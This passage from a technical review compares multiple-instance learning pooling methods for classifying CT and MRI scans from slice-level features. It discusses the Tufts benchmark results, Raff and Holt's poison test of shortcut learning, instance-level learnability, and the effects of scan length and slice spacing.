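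*TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) lets every instance influence every other. It was designed for microscope slides, where the instances are small patches of one very large image. For each pair of instances *j* and *k*, the network computes a weight proportional to exp(**q**ⱼ · **k**ₖ / √*d*), where **q**ⱼ and **k**ₖ are learned transformations of the two instances' vectors and *d* is the number of entries in each. It then replaces each vector with a weighted average over all instances. The network uses several sets of weights in parallel and repeats the process over several layers. A further step mixes nearby instances so that the output depends on their positions.

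For the example scan, each set has 35 × 35 = 1,225 weights, because the method adds one extra vector to the 34 slice vectors. A faint brightness on slice 13 could count for more because slice 14 clearly shows blood. The network has to learn such relations from scan-level labels alone.

### Pooling before or after classification

In all the designs above, the network pools the vectors and then classifies the result. A network can instead classify each slice and then pool the scores. Taking the largest slice score as the scan's score follows the standard MIL assumption, because the scan is then positive exactly when at least one slice is.

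Ilse and colleagues compared scoring each slice before combining the scores with combining the slices before scoring the scan. Scoring slices first shows which ones led to the scan's prediction, but the slice labels are unknown, so the slice classifier may learn poorly and pass its errors on to the scan. They also called the mean a bad way to combine slice scores.

Later results on head CT do not support that last judgement. In their 2026 benchmark, Harvey and colleagues tried both orders on 1,149 head CTs. Averaging gave an AUROC of 0.904 on slice scores and 0.898 on vectors. Attention pooling did better on vectors (0.894) than on scores (0.839), but the score version varied widely between runs. Across four public datasets, the two orders performed about equally well overall.

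In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) give another reason to work with probabilities. They found that combining vectors can degrade the representations the network learns during training. Harvey and colleagues' benchmark could not test this for the encoder because they kept it frozen.

### Scan-level accuracy in the Tufts benchmark

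Harvey and colleagues compared the pooling methods on nine classification tasks from seven collections of brain scans. They gave every method slice vectors from the same frozen encoder and searched over the same training settings for each. They also trained 3D convolutional networks, which process the volume as a block instead of slice by slice.

The table gives the average AUROC over three splits of the data, or five for the private collections. The last column gives the result for the better of two 3D networks, where both could run.

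| Task | Scans | Max | Mean | Attention | Smoothing | TransMIL | 3D network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, CT (OASIS-3) | 662 | 0.620 | 0.701 | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.537 |
| Alzheimer's, MRI (OASIS-3) | 1,620 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.744 | 0.816 |
| Alzheimer's, MRI (ADNI1) | 2,294 | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.680 |
| Haemorrhage, CT (RSNA) | 1,149 | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.850 |
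| Haemorrhage, CT (RSNA) | 21,744 | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.925 | Not tested |
| Covert infarct, MRI (private) | 800 | 0.648 | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| Covert infarct, MRI (private) | 10,000 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| White matter disease, MRI (private) | 800 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| White matter disease, MRI (private) | 10,000 | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.724 |

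For Alzheimer's disease and haemorrhage, mean pooling had the best score in the table or was within 0.015 of it. Harvey and colleagues also tested a pretrained 3D model, 3DINO, but its pretraining data included ADNI1, OASIS-3 and half of the RSNA scans, so its scores on those collections may be too high.

Mean pooling also trains about 25 times faster than smoothing or TransMIL. One training run on the 21,744 head CTs took 21 minutes with mean pooling, 42 minutes with attention pooling, 8 hours 43 minutes with smoothing and 9 hours 13 minutes with TransMIL. Developers have to repeat the run for each combination of settings. In the Normal Guidance paper, Harvey and colleagues tried 32 combinations on each of three data splits, for a total of 96 runs. At these speeds, 96 runs would take about 34 hours with mean pooling and 37 days with TransMIL.

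TransMIL and smoothing gained 0.005 in AUROC on the head CTs. The results varied by 0.012 to 0.014 between data splits, so a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

Mean pooling did clearly worse than the 3D network on the 800 private MRI scans, by 0.079 for covert infarcts and 0.068 for white matter disease. Harvey and colleagues tentatively explain this by the size of the lesions. Averaging collects evidence and evens out noise when the signs extend over many slices, as with Alzheimer's disease or a typical bleed, but it dilutes the signs of a covert infarct that shows on only a few.

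Results from the larger private collection only partly fit this explanation. With 10,000 scans, mean pooling came within 0.009 of the 3D network on infarcts but trailed it by 0.035 on white matter disease, which covers more of the brain. If lesion size were the main cause, mean pooling should have trailed most on infarcts. However, only 474 of those scans showed an infarct, so the infarct scores are uncertain.

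Harvey and colleagues also compared the white matter results with SAMSEG, a tool that measures the volume of white matter lesions. Using this volume as a score gave an AUROC of 0.699 on the 800 scans, within 0.01 of the best network's. Errors in the report-derived labels may therefore be limiting the performance of all the methods.

### How much the encoder matters

The benchmark's choice of encoder probably favoured mean pooling. Harvey and colleagues tried three encoders on the OASIS-3 MRI scans and used ViT-B/16 for everything else because it did best with max and mean pooling. With ConvNeXt-Tiny instead, TransMIL improved from 0.744 to 0.792 and attention pooling from 0.783 to 0.801, while mean pooling fell from 0.801 to 0.788. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show that the ranking of pooling methods can change with the encoder. MedSAM, the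 only one of the three trained on medical images, did worst with max pooling, mean pooling and smoothing, and came second with attention pooling and TransMIL.

In the Normal Guidance paper, Harvey and colleagues estimated how well any pooling method could do with their frozen encoder. They averaged only the vectors of slices that radiologists had marked as positive, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Scans without disease have no such slices, so for each one they averaged the slices at the positions marked in a randomly chosen positive scan. If they had averaged all the slices in negative scans, the classifier could have identified those scans by the dark slices at the ends of the stack, which only the negative averages would have included.

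| Scan-level AUROC | Head CT | Chest CT (embolism) | Abdominal CT (injury) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.643 |
| Mean pooling | 0.920 | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Attention pooling | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Attention pooling with smoothing | 0.925 | 0.671 | 0.648 |
| TransMIL | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

With this encoder, better pooling would barely improve results on head CT. Teneggi and colleagues trained their encoder on head CTs and reached 0.960 on other scans from the same collection. The two studies differ in more than the encoder, but the gap of 0.035 is several times larger than any difference between mean pooling and the more complicated methods on head CT.

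The pulmonary embolism results don't fit the lesion-size explanation well. The average chest scan in that dataset has about 246 slices, and a typical run of slices with a clot covers 35, so averaging should heavily dilute the signal. Yet mean pooling did as well as the learned methods. Even the best scores were low, which suggests that the frozen encoder, trained on everyday photographs, may capture so little about clots that choosing the right slices hardly helps.

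On abdominal CT, TransMIL beat mean pooling by 0.059, its largest lead among the three body parts. Harvey and colleagues suspect that the ceiling of 0.776 is too high, because 6.6 per cent of the scans do not fully cover one or more organs, which may give the classifier unintended clues.

### Artificial data with a known best answer

Researchers cannot know how well a perfect classifier would do on real scans, so Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) created artificial data, Shifted Mean, for which they could calculate that performance (*Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*). For the 2026 benchmark, they adjusted the data to resemble head CTs.

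Each artificial scan has 20 to 60 instances, each a list of 768 random numbers. In a negative scan, every number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A positive scan differs only in the first number of 12 neighbouring instances, which comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5. The network has to learn that the other 767 numbers carry no information.

A single instance provides little evidence. Even if we know which number to look at, comparing one shifted instance with one ordinary instance gives an AUROC of only 0.64. Averaging 12 instances of each kind before comparing them raises the AUROC to 0.89, but this requires knowing which instances are shifted.

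The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes estimator, does not know the location either, so it considers every possible block. Let *x*ⱼ be the first number of instance *j*. The evidence for a block starting at instance *u* is

*s*ᵤ = 0.5 · (*x*ᵤ + *x*ᵤ₊₁ + … + *x*ᵤ₊₁₁) − 1.5.

The estimator averages exp(*s*ᵤ) over all possible starting points, 23 of them in a scan of 34 instances. If this average is Λ, the probability that the scan is positive is Λ/(1 + Λ). The estimator therefore sums the values within each block and then applies log-sum-exp pooling across blocks.

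| Method, trained on 10,000 artificial scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.624 |
| Attention pooling | 0.751 |
| Mean pooling | 0.752 |
| TransMIL | 0.763 |
| Attention pooling with smoothing | 0.771 |
| Bayes estimator | 0.810 |

Mean pooling already performs close to its limit on these data. For a scan of 40 instances, averaging the informative number over the whole scan gives a theoretical AUROC of 0.75. Doing better requires finding the block, and the best method achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

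The 2025 version changed the setting to 3 informative instances among 15 to 45 and a larger shift of 2. With 10,000 training scans, max, mean and attention pooling were at least 0.04 below the Bayes estimator, and TransMIL was at least 0.03 below it. Smoothing was within 0.014 of the Bayes estimator.

Harvey and colleagues then set TransMIL's internal numbers by hand, and the model nearly matched the Bayes estimator. The design can therefore represent a near-optimal rule, but training on scan-level labels did not produce one. The researchers suggest stronger regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting noise) and designs that favour neighbouring slices from the start.

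Unlike in these data, the numbers in a real encoder vector depend on one another, and several may change when blood is present. The gap of 0.039 is therefore not an estimate of the gap on CT. On real head CTs, the best methods were within 0.002 of the estimated ceiling.

### Why a correct scan label does not settle the slices

Suppose that all the positive scans in a training set come from patients who fell, and each shows both a bleed and a swollen scalp. The negative scans show neither. Two rules then fit every training label:

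- call a slice positive if it shows blood inside the skull;
- call a slice positive if it shows a swollen scalp.

Under the standard MIL assumption, both rules give the right label for every scan, so they have the same training loss. In the example scan, the blood rule points to slices 14 to 25, while the scalp rule points to slices 28 to 32 if the swelling shows there.

A developer can look for more varied scans to tell these two rules apart. One negative scan with a swollen scalp is enough to contradict the scalp rule, since every slice of a negative scan is negative.

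However, some wrong rules would still fit the labels of any number of scans. One such rule marks a slice positive only if blood covers at least 2 square centimetres of it. If every bleed reaches that size on at least one slice, this rule gives the correct label for every scan. In the example scan, it might mark slices 17 to 22 and miss the other six slices with blood. Scan-level labels cannot correct it, because the slices it misses never change a scan's label.

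### Raff and Holt's poison test

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models can learn to call a bag positive because something is absent. The standard assumption forbids this, since it allows only the presence of something to make a bag positive.

The test uses artificial bags whose instances are lists of 16 random numbers:

1. Every bag contains background instances, with numbers centred on 0.
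2. Each positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, which have either a higher average or a wider spread than the background.
3. In training, each negative bag also contains one "poison" instance, with all its numbers close to −10. Positive bags have none.
4. In testing, the poison moves. Each positive bag now contains one, and negative bags have none.

Two rules fit the training data. The correct one is to look for positive instances, and the easier one is to call a bag positive if it has no poison. A model that learned the correct rule is unaffected when the poison moves to the positive bags in testing, but a model that relies on the poison misclassifies every test bag. Raff and Holt count a model as failing if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

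Something similar could happen with CT. If one clinic scans only outpatients, uses a distinctive head support, and contributed no haemorrhages to the training data, the network could learn to associate that support with healthy scans. If an emergency department later buys the same support, the network may miss haemorrhages there.

Raff and Holt trained each deep network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000.

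| Model | How it combines instances | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Largest instance score | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Infers a label for each instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Pools vectors, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weighted average of vectors | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
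| Hopfield | Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means the model ranked every negative test bag above every positive one. The Hopfield model did not fit the training data, so its result provides little evidence about which rule it tends to learn.

The models differ because of how they combine instances. mi-Net uses the largest instance score, which adding an instance can never lower, so it cannot use the poison as evidence against disease. In a weighted average, one instance with an extreme vector can pull the whole bag towards "negative". Mean pooling has the same weakness, and so does max pooling before classification, because the classifier can treat a high value as evidence against disease.

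Raff and Holt acknowledge that failing the test shows a model is faulty, but passing does not show that it is safe. An older method called SIL, which ignores the standard assumption by design, passed with a test AUROC of 0.998. MICA, which does not enforce the assumption either, scored 1.000.

Failing such a test is also limited evidence of how a model will behave on real data, because the poison is an extreme signal that separates the training classes perfectly, and real shortcuts are usually weaker. Attention pooling also avoided the poison in another of Raff and Holt's tests, where a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance and the poison again offered an easier rule. It learned the correct rule and scored 1.000, while mi-Net scored 0.000. A failure shows that a design permits this kind of shortcut, so the developer has to look for it in the actual training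 data.

### Theory on learning slice labels

Older theory, such as Sabato and Tishby's *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011), deals with learning to label bags. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) ask when a model can also learn to label the instances, and offer an explanation for Raff and Holt's results. They use a standard definition of learnability, which requires that, given enough training data, the model's error comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable error with probability at least 1 − δ.

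Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance may depend only on that instance's own features. They compare several ways of using attention, where *p* is the classifier:

- attention pooling: *p*(*a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₛ*h*ₛ);
- additive pooling: *p*(*a*₁*h*₁) + … + *p*(*a*ₛ*h*ₛ);
- conjunctive pooling: *a*₁*p*(*h*₁) + … + *a*ₛ*p*(*h*ₛ).

Each attention weight depends on all the instances in the bag. Attention and additive pooling multiply the features by these weights before classification, so each instance's prediction is influenced by the other instances. Conjunctive pooling classifies each instance before applying the weights. Jang and Kwon conclude that conjunctive pooling is the only type they studied that can learn instance labels when instances depend on one another. If the instances are independent, pooling plain instance scores works too, which is consistent with the success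 of mi-Net and CausalMIL.

They tested this on artificial bags of handwritten digits.

| Method | AUROC for bags | AUROC for instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best of the four at classifying bags and barely better than guessing for instances.

The theorems are weaker evidence than the experiment. Jang and Kwon define the training data as instances paired with the labels of their bags, so a clean slice from a positive scan counts as positive. "Learnable" in this sense therefore does not mean that the model finds the slices with blood. The proof of their general condition also relies on an inequality whose constants should limit how much each instance can change the total. They replace these constants with average errors, which they assume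 are about zero, so the inequality no longer supports the conclusion.

The difference between attention and conjunctive pooling also disappears for some common networks. If the classifier is linear, *p*(*h*) = **c** · *h* + *b*, and the attention weights sum to 1, both formulas give the same scan score before it is converted to a probability. They differ only in whether the developer uses the attention weight *a*ⱼ or the slice's own score *p*(*h*ⱼ) as the number for each slice. A developer who has trained such a network can get both numbers with almost no extra computation and compare them on scans with slice-level labels.

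Models that obey the standard assumption can lose accuracy at the level of the scan. Jang and Kwon also built bags whose label depended on relations between instances. On these, mi-Net had a macro-F1 score of 0.33 out of 1 and CausalMIL 0.23, compared with 0.77 for attention pooling. Accuracy also fell for haemorrhage, whose label does not depend on such relations because one slice can justify it. On the 1,149 head CTs in the Tufts benchmark, taking the largest slice score, as mi-Net does, gave an AUROC of 0.856, while averaging the slice scores gave 0.904.

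## Handling scans of different length and spacing

Harvey and colleagues report that in the RSNA collections a head CT has 20 to 60 slices, a chest CT 63 to 1,083, and an abdominal CT 41 to 1,727. A model for such scans has to accept inputs of very different lengths, and its score should depend on the disease, not on the scan's length.

The number of slices depends on how much of the body the scan covers and the spacing between slices. At a spacing of 1 mm, the example head CT would have 170 slices instead of 34. Slice thickness, the depth of tissue that the scanner averages into each image, also varies and is often close to the spacing.

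The number of slices and their thickness vary even within one collection. The chest scans in ReXGroundingCT have 104 to 1,005 slices, with thicknesses from 0.5 to 5 mm, according to *Decouple and Reason* (2026). In DeepLesion, a collection of CT slices with marked lesions, about half the slices are 1 mm thick and half are 5 mm, according to *AlignShift* (2020).

### Why many 3D networks need a fixed size

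A 3D convolutional filter can slide over a volume of any depth, so the need for a fixed depth comes from other parts of the network. In *Uniformizing Techniques to Process CT scans with 3D CNNs for Tuberculosis Prediction*, Zunair, Rahman and colleagues (2020) flattened the filter output into a list and gave each entry its own learned weights in the next layer. A deeper scan produces a longer list, and the network has no weights for the extra entries.

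Transformers can have a similar limit because many use absolute position embeddings, which give each position in the input its own vector and usually require a fixed input length (Wang, Reynaud and colleagues, 2026, *SigVLP*). Memory also limits input size. Zunair and colleagues used volumes of 128 × 128 × 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and deeper ones did not fit on their graphics card.

*DALE-CT* (Damron, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an encoder that processes one slice at a time can take every scan at its own resolution and slice count. The pooling step then combines however many vectors there are. With a 3D network, developers have to change the scan to fit the network.

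### Resampling to a common grid

Resampling computes new slices at a chosen spacing by interpolating between the existing ones. *NV-Reason-CT* resamples every scan to 2 mm in all three directions and gives the network a cube measuring 192 voxels (384 mm) on each side.

Resampled to 2 mm, the example head CT would grow from 34 slices to 85. The extra slices would be blends of their neighbours with no new information, and the sharp end of the bleed at slice 25 would become a gradual fade. *Attention-based CT Scan Interpolation for Lesion Segmentation of Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2023) reports that interpolating scans with thick slices can cause severe artefacts and a substantial loss of information. The *AlignShift* method therefore resamples only slices of up to 2 mm and leaves thicker ones as they are. Thin scans lose detail at 2 mm, since a 4 mm nodule that spans four slices at 1 mm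 then spans only two.

Some developers fix the number of slices instead of the spacing. If every scan is resized to 60 slices, a scan covering 300 mm has a spacing of 5 mm and one covering 600 mm has a spacing of 10 mm, so the same lesion spans half as many slices in the longer scan. *Bowel Obstruction Detection and Localization on Abdominal CT with Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model that uses 60 slices. Radiologists had marked a single point where the bowel narrows, and the researchers widened this mark by a fixed number of slices before resizing. With the smallest widening, an average of only 2.25 positive slices per scan remained after resizing.

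Zunair and colleagues compared three ways of reducing chest scans of about 50 to 400 slices to 64. They trained the same 3D network on 218 scans to recognise severe tuberculosis and tested it on 117. The AUROC was 0.640 with blocks of slices from the start, middle and end of the scan, 0.670 with evenly spaced slices and 0.730 with interpolation over the whole depth. However, when they left out the preprocessing step that subtracts the dataset's average brightness, evenly spaced slices scored 0.667 and interpolation 0.652. With only 117 test scans, the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

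### Cropping and padding

Di Piazza, Lazarus and colleagues (2025), in *Imitating Radiological Scrolling*, give their network 240 slices spaced 1.5 mm apart, which cover 360 mm. They crop longer scans around the centre and pad shorter ones. A 450 mm scan loses 45 mm at each end. If the only sign of disease is in one of those ends, the scan keeps its positive label but no longer shows the disease.

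A scan of 270 mm has only 180 real slices, and 60 slices of padding bring the total to 240. Di Piazza and colleagues group the slices in threes, turn each group into a vector, pass the 80 vectors through layers that let the groups influence one another, and add up the results. In this scan, 20 of the 80 vectors would come from padding, and the network has to learn to ignore them.

Wang and colleagues measured how much padding can lower a network's accuracy. Their network takes 16 slices at a time and recognises which of 12 organs are present, so the results may differ for disease. They measured F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and has a maximum of 1. With only one real slice, F1 was 0.788 when they filled the empty places with zeros and 0.918 when they repeated the real slice. With eight real slices, the gap shrank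 to 0.925 against 0.938. Wang and colleagues suggest that zeros did worse because they had not trained the network on empty slices.

A developer can also choose where to crop. In *NV-Reason-CT*, a program looks for air (anything below −500 Hounsfield units) enclosed by the body and accepts the regions it finds as lungs only if they total at least 250 mL. A lung full of fluid is well above −500, so the crop could be wrong in some of the sickest patients.

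Shrinking a scan loses fine detail and cropping it loses the overall anatomy, so *VELVET-Med* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses both shrunken scans and full-resolution blocks during pretraining.

### Taking a fixed number of slices

Suppose a chest scan has 600 slices at 1 mm and the developer takes 96 of them, evenly spaced. The selected slices are 6 or 7 mm apart. A 4 mm nodule appears in about four consecutive slices, and the chance that one of them is among the 96 is 4 × 96/600, or 64 per cent. In the other 36 per cent of cases, the network's input doesn't include the nodule, so no pooling method can recover it. A lesion that spans at least seven slices always appears in at least one selected slice.

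Averaging each run of about six slices would keep the nodule in the data, but with at most about two thirds of its original contrast. The size of the disease relative to the spacing determines which loss matters more.

Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, tested a lung nodule detector at different slice spacings. The detector was trained on marked nodule positions, not scan-level labels. It found 84.8 per cent of 408 nodules in 154 scans at a spacing of 1 mm and 71.6 per cent at 5 mm. Sensitivity was 92.4 per cent where the spacing was less than half the nodule's diameter, and 61.4 per cent where it was at least the full diameter. Nodule size probably explains part of this second difference, because small nodules are harder to find at any spacing.

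Soliman also found that sensitivity at 5 mm varied from 61.9 to 79.5 per cent depending on the nodule's position relative to the slices. The paper describes the confidence intervals at these extremes as not overlapping, but the printed intervals, 54.4–71.9 and 69.9–87.7, overlap slightly, so the position effect is plausible but uncertain.

A network may need surprisingly few slices to detect larger findings. Damron and colleagues trained attention-based classifiers on vectors that a frozen encoder produced for every slice, then tested them on 3,002 chest scans from CT-RATE using only every second, fourth or eighth slice. They measured the AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are real) against sensitivity, averaged over the findings.

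| Encoder's pretraining | Every slice | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On single slices | 0.4647 | 0.4646 | 0.4645 | 0.4630 |
| Across neighbouring slices | 0.4631 | 0.4631 | 0.4628 | 0.4616 |

A scan with 240 slices would keep only 30 in the last column, yet the AUPRC fell by less than 0.002. Neighbouring slices are largely redundant for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The result does not show that skipping slices is safe for small lesions. An average over many findings can hide a loss in one of them, and a classifier that already misses most small nodules cannot miss many more.

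*TomoGraphView* (2025) reports that performance typically improved with more views of each volume and the direction of the views also mattered. Three slices along the body gave an average AUROC of 0.734 over the study's datasets, and three slices in different directions gave 0.768. Direction made less difference with 24 views.

Wang and colleagues tested their network on blocks of 32, 64 and 128 slices. Its F1 for recognising organs was 0.961, 0.944 and 0.954 respectively, although they conclude that it improves steadily with more slices. Longer blocks also contain more organs, so the tests differ in more than length.

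### Blocks of fixed thickness

A developer can also divide the scan into blocks of equal thickness in millimetres, encode each block and pool the results. At 12 mm per block, a 600 mm scan gives 50 blocks whether it has 600 slices or 120. This removes most of the effect of spacing on the number of blocks, but a scan that covers twice as much of the body still gives twice as many.

Damron and colleagues used 12 mm blocks only to pretrain their encoder. They chose this thickness so that even the scans with the widest spacing, 6 mm, would contribute multiple slices to a block. Pretraining on blocks instead of single slices barely changed classification, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.783, but organ boundaries were located less precisely. Simple classifiers trained on the frozen slice vectors misplaced the ends of an organ by 9.9 slices on average, compared with 6.5 after single-slice pretraining.

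Blocks also limit how precisely a highlight can locate disease. Four 3 mm slices in a block share one weight, and a small lesion on the border between two blocks contributes only part of its signal to each.

Wang and colleagues used rotary position embeddings so that their network could accept blocks of different lengths. These embeddings encode the distance between two positions instead of a fixed place in a sequence. However, a block from a positive scan may contain no disease, so they couldn't simply give each block its scan's label. Instead, they used a language model to split the report by organ, and paired each block with the text about the organs visible in it.

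### How length alone changes the score

Pooling over all slices avoids the losses from resampling, cropping and skipping. But the score can then change with the number of slices, even if the patient's disease stays the same.

The effect is easiest to calculate for the rule that calls a scan positive if any slice scores above a threshold. Suppose a healthy slice has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm and the slices are independent. The share of healthy scans with *S* slices that the rule flags is

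1 − (1 − 0.002)ˢ,

which is 5.8 per cent for 30 slices and 86.5 per cent for 1,000. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent in the longer scans, the developer would have to lower the rate per slice to about 0.005 per cent, and the stricter threshold would miss more disease.

False alarms come in runs, because an artefact or a blood vessel that looks like disease on one slice usually looks like it on the next. If every run is five slices long, a 1,000-slice scan has about 200 separate chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000, and the rule flags 33 per cent of healthy scans of that length. It flags 1.2 per cent of healthy 30-slice scans. Correlation between neighbouring slices lowers both rates, but long scans still produce far more false alarms than short ones.

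The risk of a mistake also depends on why a scan is long. Going from 5 mm to 1 mm slices adds images of nearly the same tissue, so the risk should rise only a little, although thinner slices are noisier. Scanning more of the body adds new tissue, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Requiring more than one positive slice reduces these false alarms. *Deep Learning Based Automated COVID-19 Classification from Computed Tomography Images* (2021) reports that a majority vote over the slices was more accurate than calling a scan positive because of one positive slice. A majority vote suits a disease that affects much of the lung, but it would miss the bleed in the example scan because the bleed shows on only 12 of 34 slices.

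Mean pooling has the opposite problem. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes how many negative instances can overshadow a few positive ones and produce a false negative. The table extends the earlier example, in which one number in the slice vector is 2 for slices with blood and 0 for the rest. The attention example again uses these values as relevance scores.

| Pooling | Example: 34 slices, 12 with blood | Same head at 1 mm: 170 slices, 60 with blood | Head to pelvis at 5 mm: 200 slices, 12 with blood | Healthy, 200 slices |
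|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, *r* = 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0 |
| The same, without dividing by *S* | 4.71 | 6.32 | 5.62 | 5.30 |
| Attention | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0 |

Thinner slices leave the mean unchanged because the share of slices with blood stays the same. Scanning more of the body lowers the mean from 0.71 to 0.12, even though the bleed is identical.

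Log-sum-exp pooling needs its length term, the division by *S* inside the logarithm. Without it, a healthy scan of 200 slices scores 5.30, higher than the 34-slice scan with a bleed, because the sum has more terms. The length term brings the healthy scan's score to 0 at any length, but it also dilutes the bleed in a longer scan. A larger *r* reduces this dilution. With *r* = 5, the score for the scan with a bleed falls only from 1.79 at the shorter length to 1.44 at the longer one.

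Softmax, the formula for attention weights, divides by a sum over all slices, so every extra slice lowers the weight of the others. In the 200-slice scan, the 12 slices with blood together have 32 per cent of the weight, compared with 80 per cent in the shorter scan. To restore the 80 per cent, their relevance scores would have to be 4.1 higher than those of clean slices, instead of 2. In Ilse and colleagues' design, the tanh function bounds the relevance scores, so this difference has a fixed limit once training is over.

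In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that softmax attention must spread out as the number of items grows beyond the number used in training, even when the task is only to find the largest item. They propose adjusting the temperature, which divides the relevance scores and sharpens the weights when it is small, but they call this remedy ad hoc.

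*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows how large the effect can be on an artificial task, in which a network has to report the class of the highest-priority item in a set. A published softmax network was right on 22.6 per cent of sets of 4,096 items. A new layer, which compares the priorities directly and selects a single item at inference, was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items and was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets at every size up to 16,384. Selecting a single item suits a task with exactly one right item, but on scans it would bring back the false alarms of the maximum rule.

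Scan length also affects how much a model can learn from a scan's label. Ilse and colleagues expected longer bags to make learning easier, because a negative label covers every instance in the bag. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that performance on artificial bags fell as the bags grew, and attributes this to the label "at least one positive" being less informative for a large bag. Both arguments can be true, because the first is about healthy scans and the second is about positive ones.

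### Selecting slices by body region

Much of the length problem disappears if the model receives only the part of the body that matters. Ariva and Fishman (2026), in *Weakly-supervised Kidney Tumor Classification from CT Scans*, select that part without outlining any organ. They train a network called Compass to give each slice a number for its height in the body. The only training signal is the distance between slices, which every scan file provides. For two slices *i* and *j* from one scan, Compass minimises

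|*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ⱼ) − 0.1 · *d*ᵢⱼ|,

where *f*(*x*) is the number for a slice and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the slices in millimetres. Two slices 50 mm apart should therefore differ by 5. Because the same network processes all patients, slices at the same height in different people tend to get similar numbers.

To find the kidneys, Ariva and Fishman marked the highest and lowest slices containing kidney or tumour in 20 scans. They used these marks to set upper and lower limits, with a small allowance for outliers, and the program discards all slices outside the limits.

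With ten marked scans, the filter kept 95 per cent of the slices with tumour. It removed 58 to 68 per cent of the slices in scans from the study's own hospital, depending on the number of marked scans used. It always left at least one tumour slice in each positive scan, so the positive labels stayed correct.

They then trained models on scans from Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, 363 with malignant kidney tumours and 723 without, holding back 200 of these scans for testing. They also tested on two public collections, KiTS23 and TCGA-KiRC. All the public test scans show tumours, so they can only be used to measure sensitivity. FocusMIL, the second model in the table, uses the largest slice score as the score for the whole scan.

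| Model | F1, own hospital | Sensitivity, KiTS23 | Sensitivity, TCGA-KiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, all slices | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Attention pooling, kidney region only | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| FocusMIL, all slices | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| FocusMIL, kidney region only | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Filtering out irrelevant slices barely changed the results at the hospital that supplied the training data, but it greatly improved the sensitivity of attention pooling elsewhere. Ariva and Fishman explain this with Raff and Holt's finding that attention pooling can use the absence of a feature as evidence. Removing the slices leaves fewer features that can be used this way. The filter also makes scans more similar in length, which could explain the improvement too, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

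Sensitivity alone can be misleading because a model can raise it by calling more scans positive. In the same study, a 3D network trained without the filter called every scan in the hospital's test set positive, and its sensitivity on the public collections was 0.99 and 1.00. With the filter, attention pooling also called slightly more healthy scans positive at the home hospital, where its specificity fell from 0.88 to 0.85. Some of its gain elsewhere may therefore come from calling more scans positive. The F1 scores are probably also a little high, because Ariva and Fishman chose when to stop each training run based on its results on the hospital's test scans.

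### Incomplete scans

Some scans end before the whole organ is visible, and some files lose slices when software copies or converts them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) had to discard one of the chosen chest cases because it had only five slices after conversion.

Models that pool over any number of slices can score an incomplete scan. *Multi-Slice Net* (2021), which diagnoses COVID-19 from chest CT, can also learn from partial scans. But a score from an incomplete scan is not necessarily reliable. If the example file ended at slice 13, a low score would be correct for the slices the model received but wrong for the patient.

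The software should therefore check coverage before it reports a negative result. It could do this with numbers like those from Compass. If no slice in the file reaches the upper limit for the kidneys, the scan probably ends too low.

### Slice count and thickness as a shortcut

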